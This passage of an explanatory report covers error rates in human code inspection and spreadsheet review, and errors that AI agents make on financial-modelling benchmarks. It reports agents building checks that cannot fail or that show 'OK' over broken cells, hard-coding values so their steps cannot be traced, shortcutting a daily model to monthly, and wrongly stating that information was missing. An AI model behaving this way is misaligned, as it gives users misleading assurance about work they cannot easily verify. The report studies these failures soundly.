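| JPMorgan | Enter a rate that rises from 100 to 110 | The sheet gives a change of 4.8%, not about 10% |
| Barclays | Compare the number of contracts in the PDF with the number of visible rows in the original | The PDF has 179 too many |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | Change Belgium's growth figure | The average stays the same |
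| Moonwell | Compare the oracle's price with the market price | $1.12 against about $2,200 |

None of these checks requires reading the whole file or any of its formulas. The comparison with the market price would have worked even if the AI model had supplied only a number, but the tests of JPMorgan's rates and Belgium's growth need a file that recalculates. These tests are much easier to think of now that the errors are known. A reviewer in 2010 would have had no particular reason to choose Belgium, and changing the figure for any of the 15 countries inside the range would not have revealed the problem.

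## Code inspection and the review of AI-written code

Programmers make about as many errors per line as spreadsheet builders make per cell, but software firms have put far more work into finding errors. In the classic method, which Michael Fagan published in 1976, a small team reads the code line by line under strict limits on time and length. Most programmers now use a lighter kind of review, and AI models write a growing share of the code they review.

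### Fagan inspection

A Fagan inspection has four phases, according to Panko. In an opening meeting, the developer explains what the code has to do and walks the team through it. Each inspector then reads the code alone and notes possible errors. The team meets again to compare notes, agree on which errors are real and rate their severity, but leaves fixing them for later. Finally, the team reports the results. Most of what researchers know about software error rates comes from these reports.

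Participants in a code inspection have set roles, such as moderator and reviewer. Aurigemma and Panko say that inspectors must know the code and its goals extremely well before they start. A session covers about 100 statements, which are single instructions such as `labour = crew * days * hours * wage * benefits`. Inspectors have about two hours to prepare and two hours to meet, because people find a smaller share of the errors in longer sessions. Panko also cites studies of real programs in which inspectors found fewer errors when they read faster.

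These limits make inspection time-consuming. Four inspectors who use all their time spend 16 hours on 100 statements, not counting the opening meeting. At that pace, they would need 160 hours to inspect a change of 1,000 statements, which an AI agent can write in minutes.

### How many faults inspectors find

Panko gives different figures for the share of faults (errors in code) that a person finds when inspecting code without others. He and Aurigemma put it at 40 to 60 percent, but his 2006 paper gives about 40 percent and attributes that figure to experiments by Myers in 1978 and by Johnson and Tjahjono in 1997. The lower figure is safer to use because he cites specific experiments on code for it.

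A round of team inspection usually finds 60 to 80 percent of the faults in code. Three inspectors who each found 40 percent independently would together find 78 percent. Real teams often find less, probably because their members miss the same faults, as spreadsheet reviewers do.

The table applies these detection rates to 1,000 lines of code, using Aurigemma and Panko's fault rates of 2 to 5 percent of lines at first and 0.1 to 0.2 percent at shipping.

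| Stage | Faults left in 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Newly written | 20 to 50 |
| After one person inspects it (40% found) | 12 to 30 |
| After one round of team inspection (60–80% found) | 4 to 20 |
| At shipping | 1 to 2 |

Firms reach the last row by combining several rounds of inspection with testing. If three rounds each found 70 percent of the remaining faults, about 3 percent of the original faults (0.3³) would be left, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. Later rounds would probably find less than 70 percent, because the faults that survive the first round tend to be hard to find.

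Testing and inspection together take 30 to 40 percent of development effort. Even so, in a survey that Panko cites, respondents from all 84 projects said they needed more time for testing. In a separate study, Microsoft's teams spent 40 to 60 percent of their working time on testing.

All these figures predate AI-written code. They may also make the industry look better than it is, since only firms that look for faults carefully can report a fault rate.

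### Pull requests

Programmers today mostly review each other's work through pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's shared code. The author submits the changed lines, and one or more reviewers read them, comment on particular lines and ask for revisions. If the reviewers approve, someone merges the change into the shared code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a lightweight alternative to formal inspection. It needs no meeting and has no fixed limit on length. It also has purposes besides finding faults, such as spreading knowledge of the code around a team. Most changes that programmers make after a review improve the code's structure or documentation rather than correct what it does. The number of review comments is therefore a poor measure of how many faults reviewers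 found.

### Human review as AI wrote more code

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield reported in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* how review had changed in more than 2,100 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, when their methods detected no AI use in any pull request, with the nine months to June 2026.

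By the end of the period, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share is higher, because many people use AI without leaving a trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code than in early 2024.

| Pull requests | Share that a person reviewed | Comments per 1,000 lines, compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | About 80% | 46% |
| AI use detected | Typically about 8 points lower | 36% |
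| Accounts that submit in bulk | Under 30% | Too few comments to compare reliably |

A pull request counts as reviewed if someone other than its author gave it a formal review. By this measure, the share of ordinary pull requests that were reviewed barely changed. The gap for AI-assisted ones disappears when each contributor, rather than each pull request, counts equally, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit many pull requests.

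The 42 bulk accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. In early 2024, people reviewed only about half of these accounts' pull requests. That share was later under 30 percent across all repositories but about 40 percent in those active throughout the study, so part of the fall comes from a change in which projects were sampled. Only 3 to 7 percent of their pull requests had comments on specific lines. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume, not by AI use, and some may submit mostly routine updates that need little review.

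Comments per thousand lines fell more than review rates did, but part of that fall reflects the growth in code. Contributors who showed signs of using AI submitted about three times as much code as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to 36 percent of the old rate, those contributors would get 3.02 × 0.36 = 1.09 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a rate pooled across all pull requests, but it suggests that reviewers may be writing about as many comments as they used to, spread over three times as much code.

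However, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that human review of AI agents' pull requests in public projects had become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for pull requests that people wrote.

Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who had examined the code in 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 percent.

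### What fewer comments can mean

The comment rate can fall even when reviewers catch the same share of the faults. Suppose 1,000 lines of code contain 20 faults and a reviewer comments on 10 of them. If better tools later reduce the faults to 8 and the reviewer comments on 4, the comment rate falls by 60 percent but the detection rate stays at 50 percent.

Comments can also become rarer because authors fix style problems before they submit, or because the added lines are repetitive and need little discussion. Some reviewers read the code carefully and approve it without commenting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) classifies every pull request without comments as unreviewed, but acknowledges that some may have been approved in this way.

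Reviewers may also comment less because they are tired, rushed or too ready to trust the code. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", but say such measures can only indicate where to investigate.

If review had become much worse, more bugs should turn up afterwards. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and generally found no statistically significant difference between agents' pull requests and people's.

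*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined bug fixes at a company that had told its staff to double their output. After submitting a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week than after submitting other code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may simply have been busier.

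Neither result measures the share of faults that reviewers catch. Agents may get easier tasks, or they may make fewer faults while reviewers miss a larger share of them. Some bugs also stay hidden for years.

### What reviewers say about the work

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Developers described more and larger pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who took too little responsibility for AI-written code. They said these problems could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

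The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. A Fagan inspection allows each inspector up to four hours per 100 statements, and at that pace those hours would cover only 150 to 250 statements a week.

Most respondents (71 percent) agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14 percent disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI tools had already removed many small mistakes. Others had less choice, because they could no longer read everything closely. A reviewer who asks whether a change solves the right problem may notice an omission that line-by-line reading would miss, but nobody has measured whether the shift has this effect.

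Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less trouble keeping up. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65 percent said they trusted the AI-written ones less at first, and 61 percent said they demanded more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for one written by a person.

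The same team's *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which also reports on 239 practitioners, distinguishes correctness from reviewability. A correct change can still be hard to review if nobody explains its purpose or takes responsibility for it. Respondents didn't reject code simply because AI wrote it, but they wanted a person who could answer questions about it.

### Whether the label "AI-written" matters

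Experiments show less evidence of extra caution than Rahman's survey does. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. They varied whether a short description said the code's author had used AI, and whether it described the author as junior or senior.

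The AI label had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or on how many comments they wrote. But they rated identical code lower when it was labeled as a junior colleague's work. Nearly all the participants used AI to write code themselves, which may explain why the AI label had no detectable effect. Some may also not have noticed it.

Three of the four pieces of code contained seeded bugs, but Butler and colleagues did not report how many the engineers found. Some participants left no comments, even on code with bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one.

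In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues had 385 developers accept or reject a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written again had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. If AI agents produce longer and more complicated changes, that complexity could matter more than whether reviewers know who wrote them.

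*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60 percent longer where the code was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign that they read those parts more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many of these faults the participants found.

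The label in that experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. A prompt may be the most useful thing a label can contain, because it gives the reviewer at least part of a specification.

An older experiment did find that labeling code as AI-written helped people fix its bugs. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave code written by GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, to 28 people from a university. They had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes. Participants who knew that AI had written the code fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6 percent for those who didn't. Those who knew also searched the code more and reported a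 heavier mental workload.

The size of that benefit is very uncertain because each group had only 14 people. Copilot also made some mistakes that modern models would rarely make, such as setting the feather colour of a lion. A warning that code comes from a weak model may be more useful than a routine label on most of a company's code.

### How well people judge AI-written code

No controlled experiment since 2025 seems to have measured what share of the defects in ordinary AI-written programs people find. Researchers have mostly measured trust, attention, comments or decisions about a single change. So nobody yet knows whether solo inspectors, who find 40 percent of the defects in human-written code, find a larger or smaller share in code written by current models.

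The closest evidence concerns assertions, which are short lines of code that check whether a result meets a condition. For the contractor's wall, an assertion could check that the labour cost equals crew × days × hours × wage × benefits and stop the program with an error if it doesn't. Some researchers have suggested that people could review a model's assertions instead of all its code, since there is much less to read.

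In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions were right. Each assertion was about the result of a short function that worked correctly. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, at around 4 out of 5.

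Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 10 of them are wrong. At these rates, a reviewer would approve about 5 of the wrong ones and 67 of the right ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10 percent of those written to about 7 percent of those approved, and the reviewer would also reject about 23 correct ones. The real figures could differ, because participants in the experiment saw as many wrong assertions as right ones and may have been more suspicious than usual.

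Plain-English explanations did not make the programmers more accurate overall. With poor explanations, they were more confident than with none and less accurate than with good ones. When ten other programmers talked through their reasoning, they often compared an assertion with the function's description piece by piece. An assertion can match every phrase of a description and still be wrong, much as a spreadsheet can pass a cell-by-cell check and still leave something out.

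The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models from 2022 and 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. But it shows that people can read a few lines of AI-written code closely and still miss its mistakes.

One of Tang's participants thought that people were more likely to get details wrong and Copilot more likely to get the logic wrong. If that is also true of current models, their code will be harder to review, because spreadsheet reviewers found fewer planning errors than execution errors.

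### Whether code's advantage comes from reading or testing

Code does not seem much easier to check by reading than spreadsheets. People working alone find about 40 percent of the faults in code and about 60 percent of the errors in small experimental spreadsheets. The tasks are too different to show that spreadsheets are easier to inspect, but the figures give no reason to think that code is easier. Teams of three found 83 percent of the errors in Panko's spreadsheet experiment, a little above the usual range for a round of code inspection.

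Testing is a bigger difference. Programmers can split a program into modules, test each one separately and rerun the tests automatically after every change. For example, this test automates the earlier check that a third worker raises the labour cost to $864:

```
assert labour_cost(crew=3, days=3, hours=8, wage=10, benefits=1.2) == 864
```

If a model leaves out the crew and writes a function that takes only the other four inputs, this test fails immediately, so nobody has to read the function to find the omission.

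Spreadsheets are harder to test. Aurigemma and Panko point out that they lack good facilities for testing one module at a time. Panko adds that someone testing part of a sheet may have to type numbers over its formulas and then remember to restore them. The tester also needs to know the right results, and for a complex workbook the only way to get them may be to build a second one. Serious faults in a program often make it crash, while a spreadsheet usually just shows a wrong number. But a Python program that does the same calculation can also give a wrong number without crashing, so using Python does not by itself offer much protection against silent errors.

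Firms both inspect and test their code, so no one can tell from the fault rates of shipped code how much of the improvement comes from testing. Even so, code's main advantage over spreadsheets is probably that it is easier to test. People still have to read code to find out why a test failed and to judge whether the tests are right.

That second job becomes harder when a model writes the tests. A model that leaves out the second worker could write a function that returns $288 and a test that expects $288. The test would always pass, and the experiment with assertions suggests that a reviewer could easily approve it. The contractor can avoid this by working out one or two cases by hand from the original job description and giving the model only the inputs. The expected results then come from someone who knows how many people are in the crew. The contractor can also use these cases to check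 a workbook.

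## What goes wrong in spreadsheets built by AI agents

The best AI agents now build large, tidy workbooks with live formulas, and they make few mistakes in carrying out a plan. When their results are wrong, the agents have usually misread the instructions or made a choice a professional would not have made. People who review each other's spreadsheets find such errors less often than mechanical ones.

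### AI tools on the Wall Task

In 2023 the contractor's wall was too hard for ChatGPT. Thorne (2023), in *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation*, gave it a British version of the task, with granite at £5 per cubic foot, brick at £4 and wages of £5 an hour. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, put the whole bid into one formula. For granite it was:

`(20*6*2)*5*2*3*1.2*1.3`

The part in brackets correctly calculates the wall's volume, and the next number is the price of granite. But the formula then multiplies the cost of the granite by two workers and three days instead of adding their wages, and it leaves out the hourly wage and the eight-hour day. The result is £11,232, but the correct bid is £1,934.40. Thorne then explained how to calculate the wages. ChatGPT calculated them correctly in a separate formula, but its bid still multiplied everything together and came to £449,280.

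All the numbers in these formulas were hardcoded, but the bids were easy to reject because £449,280 is far too much for a garden wall.

Two years later most models could do the task. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, lists results for 20 models, of which 16 gave the right bids for both materials. (The text says that five models failed, but the table lists only four.) The wrong bids had become much more believable:

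| Model | Granite bid | Brick bid | Labour cost that would give these bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | £1,934.40 | £1,622.40 | £288 |
| Mistral and an older GPT-4 | £2,683.20 | £2,371.20 | £864 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | £2,308.80 | £1,996.80 | £576 |
| Meta AI | £2,310.00 | £1,996.80 | About £576 |

The last column is each bid divided by 1.3, to remove the profit, minus the cost of material. It shows labour at two or three times its true cost, as if the models had multiplied by the two workers or the three days twice. These bids are 19 to 46 percent too high, and a contractor in a hurry could easily send one out.

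Thorne checked only the final bids, so the results don't show how many models would have built a sheet with live formulas. Grossman and colleagues tried a tool that ran on the older GPT-4o, and its results were inconsistent. One run produced the excellent live sheet described earlier. Another, without their three instructions, produced a file that Excel had to repair, with some formulas wrong and others missing.

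In a simpler problem from the same experiments, the error was in the live formulas. The tool had to work out what a man spends on apples in a month. It made up prices and quantities for 30 days and typed in the correct daily costs, which add up to about $160. It then added a column of live formulas that multiplied each day's cost by the number of apples a second time. The total at the bottom added up that column and came to about $1,352.

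Nobody seems to have published Wall Task results for the models of late 2026. We would learn little about these models from a one-paragraph problem anyway, because agents now attempt workbooks that would take a person days.

### A test with whole financial models

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 agents on MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks written by finance experts. Each agent combined an AI model with a product built around it, such as an Excel add-in or a coding tool. It received a workbook containing instructions, assumptions, data and questions, and had to build a financial model that calculated the answers. The experts estimated that the longest task would take 33 hours for a modeller with at least three years' experience.

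The agents also received a short guide to conventions, like one a firm might give new staff. To pass a task, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and meet nearly all the applicable criteria for good spreadsheets. Between 105 and 126 of the 129 criteria applied to each task, and an AI judge graded most of them. The top agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working in the coding tool Codex, passed 16 percent of the tasks.

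That figure is a poor measure of how often the numbers were wrong, because many criteria concern layout, such as whether numbers are right-aligned. Results for accuracy alone were much better. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59 percent of tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45 percent of the hardest tasks.

Even these tests are strict. A workbook fails if a single answer is wrong, and some tasks have more than a hundred questions. An agent also fails if it hardcodes a correct answer, because nobody could then tell whether the workbook had calculated it.

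The error rate per formula could therefore be very low. Suppose a workbook's answers depend on 500 separately written formulas and errors occur independently. If all 500 are right in 59 percent of such workbooks, only about 0.1 percent of the formulas are wrong. People got 3.9 percent of cells wrong in the building experiments. The real number of separate formulas is unknown, but an agent could easily make fewer errors per formula than a person and still get two in five of these workbooks wrong.

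Poeltl and colleagues did not have people do the same tasks. They argue that a human pass rate would depend too much on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone checked their work. This is reasonable, but without a human comparison the test can't show whether a company would get fewer errors from its own staff.

Agents were most accurate on well-known calculations such as bond prices and comparisons of budgets with actual results. On one of the hardest tasks, sorting items into categories by fixed rules, every agent's answers were right. As other tasks got harder, the agents still delivered complete and orderly workbooks, but more of the answers were wrong. So a reviewer can't tell from how complete and orderly a workbook is whether the task was too hard for the agent.

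### Why the answers were wrong

For each attempt with a wrong answer, Poeltl and colleagues identified the main cause:

| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying staff a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
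| Building the model wrongly | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The mix of failures depends on how good the agent is. Among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, which the paper calls frontier agents, misreading and poor judgment caused 85 percent of the failures, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet model caused 13 percent. For the eight agents that used Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen models, the figures were 52 and 47 percent.

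Frontier agents failed less often overall, but only because they built and delivered their spreadsheets more reliably. They misread instructions at least as often, and their judgment was no better.

A reviewer has to go back to the instructions to catch a misreading of them. The salary formula in the table could refer to all the right cells and calculate correctly, and the reviewer would notice the mistake only by asking how often the company pays its staff and how much they get each time.

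Poor judgment can be harder to catch because the instructions may not mention the decision involved. In one task, agents repaid a company's debt only from its cash and left an agreed credit line unused. A finance professional would have used the credit line without being told to, but a reviewer with no finance background could compare every sentence of the instructions with the workbook and find nothing wrong.

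Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a misreading. Thorne asked models for a formula to calculate monthly interest by the "bank method". One part of the paper defines this method as treating every month as 30 days, and another defines it as counting the actual days. Both definitions use a 360-day year. On a £10,000 loan at 6 percent, the interest for January is £50.00 by the first definition and £51.67 by the second. Thorne marks formulas of both kinds as correct. A reviewer who found either one in a workbook would have to ask the bank which definition it uses.

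### Ten years of daily accounts

In the MBABench-2.0 task DayMonthYear, simple steps combine into a workbook that is hard to get right. The agent has to forecast a company's profit, cash and debts for each of 3,653 days, work out what the company is worth and answer 130 questions. Experts estimated that the task would take a person about nine hours.

At each step, an agent can use a simple method that gives the wrong answer. A cost of $100 a day should come to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but an agent that divides the yearly cost by 12 gets $3,041.67 for both. Some costs average $100 a day over the whole week but occur only on weekdays, so the agent should enter $140 for each weekday. If it enters $100, the weekly total is $500 instead of $700.

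It is easy to make a similar mistake when valuing the company. The task is to find its value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's standard function for this gives the value on 31 December 2026, so the agent has to adjust it for the 201 days in between. If the discount rate were 8 percent a year, skipping that step would make the value about 4 percent too low, and nobody would notice this from the total.

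Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, running the model Fable 5.1, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly. Another agent built the daily accounts wrongly, and its cash figure was off by about 47 million. A third avoided most of the work by modelling 120 months instead of 3,653 days.

Seven agents made the same mistake on a question about how much cash had moved through share capital and additional paid-in capital, which is money that shareholders have put into the company. The right answer was 26.4 million, but all seven gave the balance, 933.6 million, instead of the amount that had moved.

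A reviewer who traced that answer would find a formula pointing to a correct figure on the balance sheet. A second agent could easily give the same number, so asking one might only add false confidence. The seven agents can't be treated as independent, though, because the study used more agents than models and some of the seven may have shared a model.

The question may also have been unclear. People and AI models had reviewed the tasks to remove ambiguity, but seven agents giving the same wrong answer is a reason to check the wording again. Either way, an office user would get a number that answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

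The workbook with 130 correct answers still failed the benchmark. Its dates and ten-year period were hard-coded, and it broke when important inputs changed a lot. Of the 14 agents that ran in commercial products or coding tools, 11 hard-coded the period. Whoever updates such a workbook next year has to extend it by hand and can introduce new errors, though the first forecast is unaffected.

### Numbers without formulas

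A reviewer can't trace a number that the agent calculated elsewhere and pasted in. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was common in the earlier version of its benchmark, whose tasks came from modelling competitions and a training course. Experts who inspected the workbooks found that ChatGPT Pro and the Excel add-ins for Claude and ChatGPT tended to enter values where formulas should have been. The values were usually correct, so the agents could evidently do the calculations but had not put them in the spreadsheet.

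When asked to simulate trades over more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude filled the result columns with correct numbers that it had calculated outside Excel. On another task, Claude's Excel add-in hardcoded the entire model. The cell for 2019 revenue, for example, contained only the number 4957.2 instead of a formula multiplying the number of orders by the price. The add-ins hardcoded more often on hard tasks, when a reviewer most needs to see the steps.

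Frontier agents had largely stopped doing this by the time of MBABench-2.0, in which Poeltl and colleagues report that agents usually delivered live formulas driven by inputs. The two benchmarks used different tasks and instructions, so better models may not be the only reason for the change.

Some weaker agents still typed numbers instead of formulas into the summary, the page people read first. In one task, Grok 4.6 typed in a company's sales, margins and balance-sheet figures. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced a summary with 61 typed values and no formulas. If someone changed an assumption in such a workbook, the calculations would update but the summary would still show the old results.

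Agents also made errors that did not affect the result, as people do. Yen and colleagues describe a task in which Claude had to add up figures for the previous four quarters. The range in its formula was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the answer was still right. A reviewer who compared the answer with a known correct result would have approved it.

### Formulas that are hard to read

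On harder tasks, agents often packed several steps into one cell. For the brick wall, this would look like:

`=(B2*B3*B4*B11+B5*B6*B7*B8*B9)*(1+B12)`

With the right inputs, this gives the correct bid of $1,372.80. But the sheet no longer shows the $480 for brick, the $576 for labour or their $1,056 total. A contractor who knows roughly what three days of labour cost can check the $576 quickly only if it has its own cell.

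In one of the hardest tasks, Claude Cowork answered every question correctly, but its workbook had nested formulas in roughly 150,000 cells, each combining several functions that choose, look up and add values. Poeltl and colleagues call such workbooks very hard to review, so a reviewer would have had great trouble confirming that the answers were correct.

Size matters less if the formulas repeat. In another task, GPT-6 Astra copied about 122,000 formulas across 1,200 columns. That is about 100 per column, so a reviewer could read one column and have software confirm that the others match. When an agent copies a block of calculations for each scenario and changes a few cells in each copy, the reviewer also has to find those changes.

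Labels that should help reviewers were sometimes wrong. Financial modellers usually put typed inputs in blue, formulas in black and links to other sheets in green, so that a reader can spot a hardcoded value by its colour. Nearly every agent explained this colour scheme in its workbook, but many then applied it inconsistently. One workbook had a note that the figures were "rounded to $0.01", but the cells only displayed two decimal places, and none of the 12,483 formulas below the note rounded anything.

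The Excel add-ins left out more of the notes and sources that help a reviewer follow a model. They also seldom gave important inputs range names, which counts as a fault in the benchmark. That standard may be wrong for some users, since novices in earlier experiments found fewer errors in workbooks with range names.

### Checks that cannot fail

Nearly all the agents included a sheet of automatic checks, usually with a cell on the cover that showed whether they had all passed. Many of these checks could never have found anything wrong, so a pass is less reassuring than it looks.

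In one task, GPT-6 Astra forecast each figure as the average of the past five years. It then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest past values. An average always lies in that range, so the check would pass however bad the forecast was.

The same thing can happen with the wall if an agent forgets the second worker and then checks that the total cost equals labour plus materials. The total is $288 + $480 = $768, so the check passes. Comparing the labour cost with last year's bill for a similar job could expose the mistake, because that bill doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the task.

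Claude Code and Claude Cowork did this better than most when they ran Fable 5.1, often comparing results with outside benchmarks or with ranges set by judgment. But some of those ranges came from the model's own inputs.

A warning cell can also hide a broken check. On one task, Grok 4.6 used this formula:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

In one workbook, a formula on the cover summarizes 24 checks by counting the cells that contain "FAIL" and showing "OK" if there are none. But when a check breaks, its cell contains an error such as #VALUE!, which the formula does not count, so the cover would show "OK" even if all 24 checks were broken. Poeltl and colleagues found this fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents. It would be safer to count the checks that passed and show "OK" only if all 24 did.

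Another workbook, built by Claude's Excel add-in running Opus 5, showed "ALL CHECKS PASS" in its summary while the debt calculation contained #NAME? errors. A reviewer who opened the debt sheet would have seen the errors at once, but the message gave them a reason not to open it.

### Items missing from a correct list

Agents also leave things out when they read an existing workbook. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 questions that professionals might ask a colleague about a spreadsheet. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3 percent of its attempts, and the median score was 19.3 percent.

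These scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary questions, because the professionals started from work that models had already got wrong. The test also graded written answers, not workbooks, so it shows more about how agents misread spreadsheets than about how they build them. But an agent often has to read one workbook before building another.

One question required a table of property tenancies whose rent discounts were about to end or whose leases someone could soon break. The model Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed six tenancies but left out three that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. Those three were on a separate sheet called BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them.

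A reviewer who checked each row of that table would find six correct tenancies and no errors. To find the three missing tenancies, the reviewer would have to notice that the question had two conditions and that every row met the first, then search the original workbook for leases that met the second.

GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of mistake with a medical data dictionary, a list of the codes used in a health study. When asked for the codes that identify housebound patients, it gave three correct codes, but the dictionary had eight. If an agent used only those three to count housebound patients, the count would be too low even if all its formulas were right.

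Models also reported that information was missing when it was in the workbook. In another test, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products as ready and stated that the workbook didn't list who was handling a pending certificate. Another sheet did list this, and it showed that only one of the products had clearance. Wrongly reporting that information is missing may be riskier than not mentioning it, because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking.

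Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of code can list every sheet, comment, filter and image in a workbook. A reviewer can ask the agent for that list and for what it took from each sheet. If the agent had taken nothing from the BreakClauses sheet for a table about break clauses, the gap would have been obvious.

### How many of these errors a reviewer might find

No experiment has measured how often reviewers detect errors from each cause in the MBABench-2.0 results. For a rough estimate, we can treat building and delivery failures as mechanical errors and assume that reviewers find 80 percent of those and 40 percent of all other errors. These rates are guesses, based loosely on how well reviewers found different types of error in people's spreadsheets. Frontier agents' errors are 13 percent mechanical, so the overall detection rate would be 0.8 × 13% + 0.4 × 87%, or about 45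 percent. The last column of the table instead uses student reviewers' detection rates for natural errors, which were 69 percent for execution errors and 48 percent for planning errors.

| Whose errors | Mechanical share | Detection at 80% and 40% | Detection at 69% and 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agents | 47% | 59% | 58% |
| Frontier agents | 13% | 45% | 51% |
| People, in Panko and Halverson's experiment | 23% | 49% | 53% |
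| People, in the 1998 Wall Task experiment | 3% | 41% | 49% |

Reviewers would find a smaller share of the errors as agents improve, with either set of rates. But frontier agents' errors don't look harder to find than people's, because the share reviewers would find falls between the shares for the two human experiments.

The categories match only roughly. Anyone who opens a workbook will see if all the answer cells are blank, so 80 percent is too low for that kind of failure. It may be too high for a missing 46th loan payment. The person who wrote the instructions might spot a misreading more easily than a colleague who has only the file.

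The shares also count failed attempts, not wrong cells. A workbook with one misread instruction and three wrong references counts once, under its main cause, so the mix of causes could be different for smaller errors. The assumed rates come from people who read small sheets, and reviewers would probably find fewer errors of every kind in a workbook with 150,000 nested formulas.

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily leave more errors in a spreadsheet, because frontier agents make fewer errors overall. Suppose that weaker agents make 100 errors, of which 52 are misreadings or poor judgment. Frontier agents make about as many errors of those kinds, so if these 52 are 85 percent of their total, they make about 61 errors. At the first set of rates, reviewers would miss about 41 of the weaker agents' errors and 34 of the frontier agents'.

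In this example, the better agents make 39 percent fewer errors, but the number that reviewers miss falls by less than a fifth, because reviewers would have caught most of the errors the better agents avoid. With either set of agents, reviewers miss about 31 misreadings and errors of judgment, and reading the formulas more carefully would catch few of them.

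## Experiments with people checking AI-made spreadsheets and analyses

Most measurements of how often reviewers find errors come from spreadsheets that people built. Researchers have also watched people check work by AI models and tested tools meant to help them. People usually liked the tools that showed more of the steps, but where researchers measured performance, the gains were small or too uncertain to rely on.

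### Following the steps or looking at the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), 22 analysts at a large software company checked analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. They could read the AI's explanation and code, and open the original data and the tables the AI had produced along the way. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error.

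One task asked how many items bought in November had been returned to the seller. The AI's code ran correctly, but it added up the units when the person asking wanted the number of different products. In an illustration from Gu and colleagues, this mistake gives an answer of 5 instead of 2.

An analyst can check an AI's work by asking what the AI did or whether the data make sense. In 41 of the 52 checks, people started with what the AI did. They often turned to the data once something looked wrong.

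Each approach found errors that the other could easily miss. Two analysts noticed from the AI's explanation that it had filtered flight data in the wrong order. Another task asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI left out the brand "Nivea Men". A filter for "Nivea" looks right in the code, but an analyst noticed the second brand in the product table. General knowledge also helped someone spot *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films.

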